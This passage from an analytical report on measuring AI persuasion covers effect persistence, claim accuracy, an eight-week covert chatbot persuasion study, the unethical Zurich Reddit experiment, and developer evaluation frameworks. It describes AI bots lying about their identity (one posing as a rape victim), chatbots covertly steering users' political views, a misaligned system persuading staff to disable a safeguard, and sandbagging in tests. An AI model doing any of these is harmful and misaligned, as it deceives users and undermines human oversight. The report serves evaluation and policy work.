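| Several models, ten British policies | Median 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | About a seventh |
| Claude Opus 4.6, donations | About 4.5 months | 21.3 points of a £1 bonus | Not detectable | Unknown |

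Opinions don't seem to drift back at a constant rate. If people kept 40% of the effect each month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. Either the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly, or the effect of newer models' arguments lasts longer. The studies don't show which, because they used different models and issues.

The persistence of even a small effect suggests that the original measurement picked up some real persuasion. Some participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, which would inflate an effect measured straight after the conversation but is much less likely to explain a difference ten months later.

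The donation follow-up, which gave people a new £1 bonus and a new choice, was not very sensitive. The original control group had only 341 people, so even the first estimate was uncertain by nearly 5 points either way. If the effect on donations had shrunk to a seventh of its original size, as the effect on opinions did, about 3 points would have remained, which the study would probably have missed.

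How much the fading matters depends on the goal. A fundraiser keeps the first donation even if the donor would refuse next time, and a campaign that reaches people the day before an election needs the effect to last one day. A persuader who can talk to the same people again could also top it up. If every monthly conversation added as much as the first and 40% of the total survived each month, the effect would build up to

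$$\frac{1}{1-0.4} \approx 1.7$$

times that of a single conversation. Nobody has tested this, and later conversations may well add less, because people who already mostly agree have less room to move.

We also don't know whether the configuration with the largest immediate effect still has the largest effect a month later. Finding out would be expensive because it would take many more participants. If two configurations each kept 40% of their effect, a 3-point difference between them would shrink to 1.2 points, and detecting the smaller difference would take about 2,600 people per group instead of 410.

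### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each factual claim in their conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). In the most persuasive conditions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in the average condition. The models also made more claims in those conditions, about 22 per conversation rather than 5.6, so people received about seven times as many inaccurate claims.

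Much of this comes from the information prompt. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 release of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 72% and 82% in the third experiment. This may be because a model told to supply many facts runs out of accurate ones.

The evidence suggests that the false claims are mostly a by-product and not what makes these configurations persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information, it was 0.73 points less persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt (the interval ran from roughly 1.7 points less to 0.3 points more). But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how much lying can persuade. It is more convincing that, across all the conditions, those with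 more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the researchers had accounted for the total number of claims.

People also seem unable to tell false claims from accurate ones. In the conversations that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

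If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, requiring accuracy makes a persuader less effective only by reducing the number of claims it can make. Removing the false ones would cut 22 claims to about 15.5. If each doubling of claims adds 2.6 points of persuasion, as the word-limit experiment suggested, the effect would fall by about 1.3 points.

This reasoning applies to policy questions, where both sides have real evidence to draw on, but it fails when the AI argues for a false claim. When Costello and colleagues limited GPT-4o to accurate arguments for conspiracy theories, its persuasive effect fell by more than half, partly because those arguments were weaker. An evaluator worried about disinformation should therefore measure the ceiling for false claims directly.

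### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A chatbot's owner could try to influence users without their noticing, by slipping arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with a chatbot they built. They had 3,160 registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Everyone else used a normal version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

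| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| The same, converted to a 0 to 100 scale | About 1 | About 12 |
| Votes for a payment of $1,500 a month, if the answers were votes (percentage points) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The study's summary reports the last row, 1 point for the covert version against 21 for the open conversation. These figures count only people who crossed into or out of support, so they can't be compared with persuasive effects on a 0 to 100 scale. The open conversation's converted figure of 12 is comparable with those effects, and it is close to the 13.9 points that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in Britain. The open conversation therefore worked about as well as expected from earlier experiments,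 and the covert version had about a tenth of its effect.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the tenfold difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw a mention of basic income. Being in that group raised the chance of hearing the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, which implies an effect of 0.068 standard deviations on the people the argument reached. Adjusting for exposure in this way reduces the difference from tenfold to fivefold.

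The rest may be due to how little the chatbot said. Its sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded by the final survey. It was larger among people who had a suitable opening in the last day before the survey, though Velez and colleagues did not randomise the timing. Repetition seems not to have helped, since the third of users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings heard the argument 2.4 times as often as the bottom third but showed no larger effect.

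Users in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot felt biased or was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they did not use it significantly less during the study.

This is not a ceiling for covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues used an automated search to find a good instruction, but they scored the candidates on how often and how naturally the subject came up, and whether it did so equally for both sides. They did not measure how well the instructions changed minds. They also used no persuasion training and told the chatbot to make its case at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two. A company willing to take more risks might persuade more effectively.

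Other choices made persuasion easier. The researchers picked a policy on which few Americans have firm views and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, when only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, they added economic news and suggested topics. The result is good evidence that one restrained instruction has a small effect, even in favourable conditions. A small effect could still matter for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, and Velez and colleagues note that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

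### What consenting volunteers can't show

Experiments may also understate what a determined persuader could do. Kowal and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically try to talk volunteers into violence, and that simulated listeners are too unrealistic to replace them. They add that even a low success rate matters on the most serious topics, which makes an average effect the wrong measure. For example, a terrorist recruiter who persuades one person in 1,000 has an average effect close to zero. It is also hard to ethically study a system that spends months becoming someone's confidant before it asks for anything.

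Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, compares two tests, and the gap between their results seems to show how large the understatement is. Both tests involve ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose users award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. OpenAI had models write replies to ChangeMyView posts and paid contractors to rate them. GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI replies on the forum itself, the AI reached about the 98th percentile. Linch takes the gap as a sign that ordinary experiments don't bring out all of a model's ability.

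The Zurich draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three versions of the system.

| Version | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Saw only the post | 17% (95% interval 12 to 23) |
| Also had personal details inferred from the user's history | 18% (13 to 25) |
| Fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas | 9% (5 to 14) |
| Human comments | 3% |

The gap between the 78th and 98th percentiles is weak evidence, because the two tests measured different things. OpenAI's contractors judged how persuasive an argument seemed, while the Zurich researchers counted people who said they had changed their minds. Chen, Kalla and colleagues criticise OpenAI for measuring perceived persuasiveness, citing research that finds it is rarely correlated with actual persuasiveness.

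The percentiles also have different meanings. The Zurich draft ranks the AI against the average success rates of users with at least 30 comments. If OpenAI's figure ranks single replies, the two percentiles could differ even for an equally good AI, because averages vary less than individual replies. Suppose that differences between users make up 14% of the variation in reply quality (an invented figure), and that individual replies and users' averages are both roughly normally distributed. An AI that beats 78% of individual replies would then beat 98% of users' averages, which would account for the whole gap.

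Finally, the systems were different. The two more successful versions of the Zurich system drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, though Linch describes the system as GPT-4o. The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model chose one through a knockout tournament. The bots also lied about who they were, in one case posing as a rape victim. If the Zurich system was more persuasive, the use of several models, the tournament and the lies may explain it better than the setting does.

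The Zurich results have a weakness too, because the researchers discarded posts that users later deleted, leaving 478 of 1,061. Even if none of the discarded posts had produced a delta, the two better versions would have succeeded about 8% of the time, still well above the human rate. So the study is decent evidence that AI can persuade people on a forum where they have asked others to change their minds, but it doesn't measure how much ordinary experiments miss.

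### The ethics of the Zurich study

The people on the forum had not agreed to take part. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the bots posted 1,783 comments over about four months. According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful content, the team planned to tell the community afterwards, and a university ethics committee approved the study.

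The committee that approved the experiment had warned that it would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, a university spokesperson told 404 Media (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Its decisions were not legally binding. The researchers did not follow the recommendations, Retraction Watch reported, and the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The forum's moderators wrote, "We think this was wrong" (quoted in Live Science, *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*). Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish.

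The critics have the better case. Checking comments for harmful content doesn't make up for inventing a history of sexual assault to win an argument with a stranger, or for guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts without asking. Linch agrees the study was unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, since malicious persuaders will also lie. That is a fair point about the data, but it doesn't justify collecting them.

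Velez and colleagues show that researchers can study covert persuasion with much less deception. Their participants gave informed consent and knew that they might encounter persuasive material, but not its subject. The warning may have put some people on guard and reduced the effect. An evaluator should accept this possible reduction and report it as one reason the measured ceiling is a lower bound.

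### Getting people to listen

The opposite concern is that experiments overstate real influence because they pay participants for their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly noted that the long, fact-filled conversations that worked best in their study may be the ones people are least willing to have.

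Chen, Kalla and colleagues measured people's willingness to talk with a political chatbot by running adverts on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw the offer, 73 (about 0.9%) wrote at least two messages. The volunteers they recruited through a survey panel were also more willing to engage than the people who came through the adverts, so results from the panel may overstate both how many people would have a conversation and how much it would affect them.

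The same study estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison depends heavily on how much of an advert's effect in a survey would carry over to real life. Chen, Kalla and colleagues asked 12 experts to estimate that share. The median answer was 14%, but the $100 figure is based on the lowest, 1%, and the chatbot's figure was not discounted at all. With the median answer, adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. A chatbot would have to become roughly seven to ten times as persuasive to match that, far more than any elicitation method has achieved.

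These results support Simon's argument as far as mass persuasion is concerned. If $q$ is the share of an audience that has the conversation, $E$ the persuasive effect and $r$ the share of the effect that lasts, then

$$\text{average change across the audience} = q \times E \times r.$$

With 0.9% of people taking part and an effect of 12.9 points, the average change is about 0.12 points at first and 0.02 after ten months. Better elicitation raises only $E$. Making the model 27% more persuasive would raise the initial change to about 0.15 points, while getting 2% of people to take part would more than double it.

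A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to buy their attention, but it still has to bring up the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and nearly 6% involved politics, policy or social issues in general. Any one user rarely has such a conversation, but there are very many across all users, and they may become more common as people rely on chatbots more.

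The attention argument is much weaker for a persuader who needs to convince only a few people. A fraudster can concentrate on the one person who replies, and a misaligned AI system may already be talking every day with the staff who supervise it. In both cases $q$ is close to 1. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a system that also influences the target's allies and social media, until it shapes nearly everything the person sees. No experiment has tested conditions close to these, so the argument remains speculative, but low uptake of a Facebook advert is not evidence against it.

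Linch weighs the laboratory results against the apparent scarcity of real-world AI persuasion, gives more weight to the scarcity, and places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional. This is a reasonable estimate of how much influence AI has had so far but a poor guide to its capability, because real-world influence can be small when few people have tried to use AI this way or when they have failed to reach an audience. An evaluator assessing a mass campaign should multiply the ceiling by realistic figures for uptake and persistence. If the persuader has a captive target, the ceiling needs no discount for uptake, and it may be too low because no ethical experiment could include the methods that persuader would use.

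## Reporting a ceiling alongside typical performance

A useful report gives the ceiling alongside typical performance and describes the prompting and fine-tuning the evaluator tried to get from one to the other. Readers can adjust a ceiling for uptake, persistence or a different actor only if they know how the evaluator reached it. A statement such as "this model can move people by 15 points" omits nearly everything they need, including how far the model moves people when nobody has tried to make it more persuasive.

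### What to include

| Item | Mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|
| The actor and the budget | Assuming that anyone with a subscription could reach the ceiling, or that nobody could exceed it |
| Model version, date and whether it could refuse | Mistaking refusals for inability, or applying the figure to a later release with the same name |
| Methods tried and not tried | Reading "we found nothing larger" as "nothing larger exists" |
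| Number of configurations searched | Taking a lucky configuration for a good one |
| Rule for choosing the winner | Missing that the evaluator picked the most flattering of several outcomes |
| Confirmation sample | Treating the top result of a search as an unbiased measurement, despite the winner's curse |
| Effect with its interval | Ranking two systems that differ by no more than chance |
| Effects of default behaviour and of a plain persuasion prompt | Reading a gain over one baseline as a gain over the other |
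| Outcome, population and length of contact | Treating a change in stated opinion as a change in votes |
| Effect at follow-up | Assuming that the effect lasts |
| Number and accuracy of claims | Assuming that the model persuaded people with the truth |

The evaluator should measure both baselines in the same weeks as the ceiling, using the same model, issues and population. The evaluator should also report an uncertainty interval for the gap between the ceiling and each baseline. If the ceiling and a baseline each have a margin of error of 1 point, and the two estimates are independent, the margin of error for the gap is about 1.4 points.

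The reason an evaluator didn't try a method matters as much as the method's name. Skipping a method because the actor couldn't afford it is harmless, but skipping it because the developer wouldn't give access to the weights is a serious omission if the actor has them.

Population belongs on the list because effects vary between countries. When Akbulut and colleagues compared Britain, the United States and India, every outcome they measured differed between at least two of the three, and India differed significantly from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons. The differences weren't all in the same direction, so an evaluator can't adapt a ceiling measured in Britain for use in India by scaling it up or down.

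### Showing how the effect grows with effort

An effort curve plots the largest confirmed effect against the effort spent finding it, measured in whatever limits the actor, such as money, participants or configurations tried. Unlike a single figure, it shows whether the evaluator stopped because the gains ran out or because the budget ran out.

Each point on the curve needs to be confirmed separately on new people. Otherwise the winner's curse will make the curve rise even when the search achieves nothing. The table extends the earlier worked example, in which the average configuration moves people by 9 points and each estimate has a standard error of 1.5.

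| Configurations tried | Highest estimate, if all are equally persuasive | Confirmed effect, if all are equally persuasive | Confirmed effect, if true effects have a spread of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 9.0 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 100 | 12.8 | 9.0 | 11.7 |
| 500 | 13.6 | 9.0 | 12.2 |

An evaluator who plotted the highest estimates would see steady progress up to 500 configurations, although none was better than the first.

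The last column shows a search that works. Its values are still rising at the end, so the evaluator has not reached the maximum, and the slope roughly indicates what an actor with more resources could add. Going from 50 configurations to 500 adds 0.8 points, so the forecast is that another tenfold increase in this kind of search would add a little under a point. That forecast should be reported separately from the ceiling. The effort axis should be logarithmic, because on a linear axis the same curve would seem to level off by about 100 configurations.

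A flat curve shows only that the methods tried have stopped making the model more persuasive. If Hackenburg and colleagues had tried only imitation training on the Llama models, they might have concluded that the models were close to their limit, but selecting replies added 2.32 points.

A curve can also look flat because the test has too few participants. An evaluator would need about 41,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.3-point rise between 50 and 100 configurations. Anyone who reports that a curve has levelled off should state the smallest rise they could have detected.

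### An example report

This example uses the 15.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for their most persuasive conditions. "Missing" marks what the study can't supply.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | Missing. The methods would suit a funded group that can pay for tens of thousands of conversations |
| Effort | 76,977 responses from 42,357 people across the whole study |
| Model version | A mixture of systems, probably including many conversations with GPT-4.5 |
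| Methods tried | Eight prompts, imitation training (open models only), selection from 12 or 20 replies, personal data |
| Methods not tried | Persuasion training on the strongest models, reinforcement learning, selection from more than 20 replies, a wide search over prompts |
| Configurations searched | 128 in the third experiment, plus those in the first two |
| Selection rule | The 500 conversations with the highest predicted effect, using predictions fitted to other data |
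| Confirmation sample | Missing. Nobody chose one system and retested it on new people |
| Effect | 15.9 points. The interval is missing, but would be roughly 14.3 to 17.5 |
| Gap from a plain persuasion prompt | About 5 points using the third experiment's average as the baseline, or 8 using the average for the whole study |
| Gap from default behaviour | Missing. No group discussed the issue with an uninstructed model |
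| Outcome | Stated agreement with a British political stance, straight after a text conversation |
| Follow-up | Missing for these conditions. GPT-4o conversations kept 36% and 42% of their effect after a month |
| Accuracy | 29.7% of claims inaccurate, with about 22 claims per conversation |
| Effort curve | Missing. Each experiment used only one number of candidate replies |

Hackenburg and colleagues set out to compare methods, not to certify one system, but the missing entries still limit what a risk assessor can conclude from the 15.9 figure. For example, part of the gap from the plain prompt comes from choosing a stronger model, so neither the 5-point nor the 8-point difference measures what effort would add to GPT-4.5's persuasiveness.

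Filling the most important blanks would be fairly cheap. An evaluator could randomly assign 1,500 people to each of three versions of a model (as shipped, with a plain persuasion prompt, and in its best configuration) and 1,000 more to a control group. This would give both gaps and a confirmed ceiling for one system. Participants' time would cost about £10,000, at nine minutes per conversation and the £12 an hour assumed earlier.

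### Google's tests for harmful manipulation

Google has the most developed public process among the large developers. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release without further safeguards. A model reaches the critical level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" to give warning before a model reaches that level.

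Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the first test of a new model against this level. Google recruited 610 people in the UK. Some talked with a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of optional manipulative techniques, and the rest read flashcards with common arguments. Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the results were not near the alert threshold.

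Google tested several versions of Gemini 3 Pro during development and published results for the final one. Google doesn't say whether any of these versions had its refusals removed. Akbulut and colleagues, whose larger study sets out the method, probably used a version with safeguards, since they suspected that guardrails had weakened their health results.

Google also did little to make the model more persuasive in the manipulation test. Its account mentions no persuasion training, reply selection, use of personal data or search for better instructions. The result is therefore closer to a baseline than a ceiling.

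The lack of a significant difference from Gemini 2.5 Pro isn't very reassuring either. According to the report, 421 people were in the group that talked with a model. If each of the two models had that many, and half of them started out opposed to the model's position, the share of people who switched sides would have had to differ by about 12 to 14 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the 421 were divided between the models, the difference would have to be larger.

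The published result was also narrower than the critical level, which covers high-stakes settings in general. The Gemini 3 Pro test measured opinions, petitions and donations, whereas Akbulut and colleagues later found the model most effective on financial decisions. They concluded that results in one domain don't reliably predict results in another.

Google published its results as odds relative to the flashcards but left out the number readers most need, the alert threshold that would have triggered concern. Without it, nobody outside Google can judge how close to the threshold "near" means. Odds relative to one-sided flashcards also can't be converted into points relative to a neutral control group, so the result is hard to compare with AISI's.

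The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* still describes the manipulation level as exploratory. It commits the company to testing models with suitable supporting software and computing power, and acknowledges that others may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than Google puts into assessing risk. That is a good reason for a large safety margin, but Google doesn't say how large its margin for manipulation is.

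Google's rule for retesting could also miss a jump in persuasiveness. Google relies partly on a model's size and general benchmark scores to decide whether a new round of post-training has changed it enough to need a full assessment, though it may also run lighter versions of the specialised tests. An update like the one that added 3.50 points to GPT-4o's persuasive effect might not look important on a general benchmark.

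Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has about 15 pages on harmful manipulation, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro. They include separate subsections on independent external testing and on elicitation, although the elicitation subsection is less than a page long.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction. Its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Google's, originally listed persuasion among the risks to test for before release. In 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's written persuasion as a medium risk and its voice persuasion as low. In the o1 system card later that year, it reported results from before and after safety training, which is good practice because it helps separate ability from willingness. But OpenAI's best-known persuasion test, based on ChangeMyView, measured only how persuasive arguments seemed.

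In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's tracked risks. It said it would handle the problem through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political uses of its products and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be sudden or impossible to remedy. Persuasion fits that condition poorly, since most campaigns work slowly and opponents can answer them. Google uses similar reasoning to justify only moderate security for models that reach its manipulation level.

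The argument is reasonable for mass political persuasion, but much weaker for fraud, or for a misaligned system that persuades one engineer to disable a safeguard. Usage rules also don't measure what a model can do. OpenAI released the March 2025 version of GPT-4o a few weeks before changing the framework, and it was outside researchers who showed how much more persuasive that version was than the earlier one.

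In an early test in 2024, Anthropic had people rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading a short argument by a person or a model, and published the arguments and ratings. Linch summarises the result as Claude 3 being roughly as persuasive as the human writers. The test used single messages and a few prompts, so it gave little evidence of how persuasive the model could be in a conversation or after a longer search for prompts. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recognised highly persuasive models as a potential risk but made no commitments about them, saying the capability was not yet well enough understood.

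xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The industry therefore has no agreed position even on whether a developer should test for persuasion before releasing a model.

### AISI's research

AISI has published far more about elicitation than the developers have. Its 2025 study reports the models, prompts, training methods, sample sizes and accuracy figures, and includes the methods that failed.

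The study is limited as an early warning because its results came out late. Its newest model dates from March 2025, but the preprint appeared in July and the article in *Science* in December. By then the ceiling was nine months out of date, a long time when a single update can make a model much more persuasive. The follow-up by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues appeared sooner after the release of the models it tested, but it used only one good instruction for changing attitudes, so those models' ceilings remain unknown.

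Combining the two approaches would work better than either alone. A developer has early access to the model and can remove its refusals, while AISI has experience searching for persuasive configurations and no commercial reason to want a low result.

### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns some of these recommendations into commitments for signatories that develop the most advanced models. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks these developers must always assess. They must also match their elicitation to the means of likely misusers and guard against a model deliberately underperforming in tests.

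Taking the first of these duties seriously for persuasion would require much more than one adversarial instruction. A funded group can retrain an open-weight model and choose among its replies, so a developer releasing weights would have to test both methods. The developer of a closed model would have to consider at least prompt search and reply selection, because neither needs access to the weights.

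Akbulut and colleagues note that the code, like the EU's AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, which researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment. They measured milder outcomes instead, such as giving up part of a bonus. The code doesn't specify how many points of opinion change, or how many pence given up, indicate a risk of serious harm, so somebody still has to decide.

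The other is publication. Signatories send their full reports to the EU's AI Office, but they have to publish only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risk. They can also leave out sensitive details. A developer could therefore meet the elicitation duty without outsiders learning what it tried.

### Whether to publish a ceiling

Publishing a ceiling warns the public and lets outsiders check a developer's claim that a model is safe to release. Developers have an incentive not to search hard for the prompts and fine-tuning that make a model most persuasive. If a developer reports only that a model stayed below a threshold, readers can't tell whether the model is a weak persuader or the search was inadequate. Publication also makes corrections public. For example, Akbulut and colleagues revised their published results on manipulative cues after finding an error in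 how they had filtered the data.

The case against publishing is that a good report on elicitation is also advice for propagandists. A campaign manager who read the 2025 study would learn to pay for a strong model and a fact-heavy prompt before buying voter data. An effort curve would be even more useful to the manager, because it shows how much a campaign would gain by spending more.

Other people do reuse arguments that a developer releases. Dalmiere and colleagues trained models on the ones Anthropic released in 2024, as did Chang and colleagues. Both groups were doing research, but a propagandist could have downloaded the same files.

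The best compromise is to publish effects and describe methods in general terms, while withholding trained weights, the data behind them and any prompts that took a long search to find. How much to withhold should depend on how hard it would be for an adversary to reproduce. Keeping the information prompt secret would protect almost nothing, since anyone can think of telling a model to use facts and evidence. But collecting the reward model's 56,283 conversations again would cost around £100,000, and releasing them would save an adversary most of that expense.

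Outsiders can't repeat the test if these materials are withheld. A developer could reduce this problem by giving them in confidence to AISI or the EU's AI Office, which could run the winning configuration on new people and publish whether the effect held up. Google already aims to share evaluation designs and results with governments where appropriate, but this commitment applies once it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety. Outside checks are needed earlier, when a developer says that its model has not reached that level.
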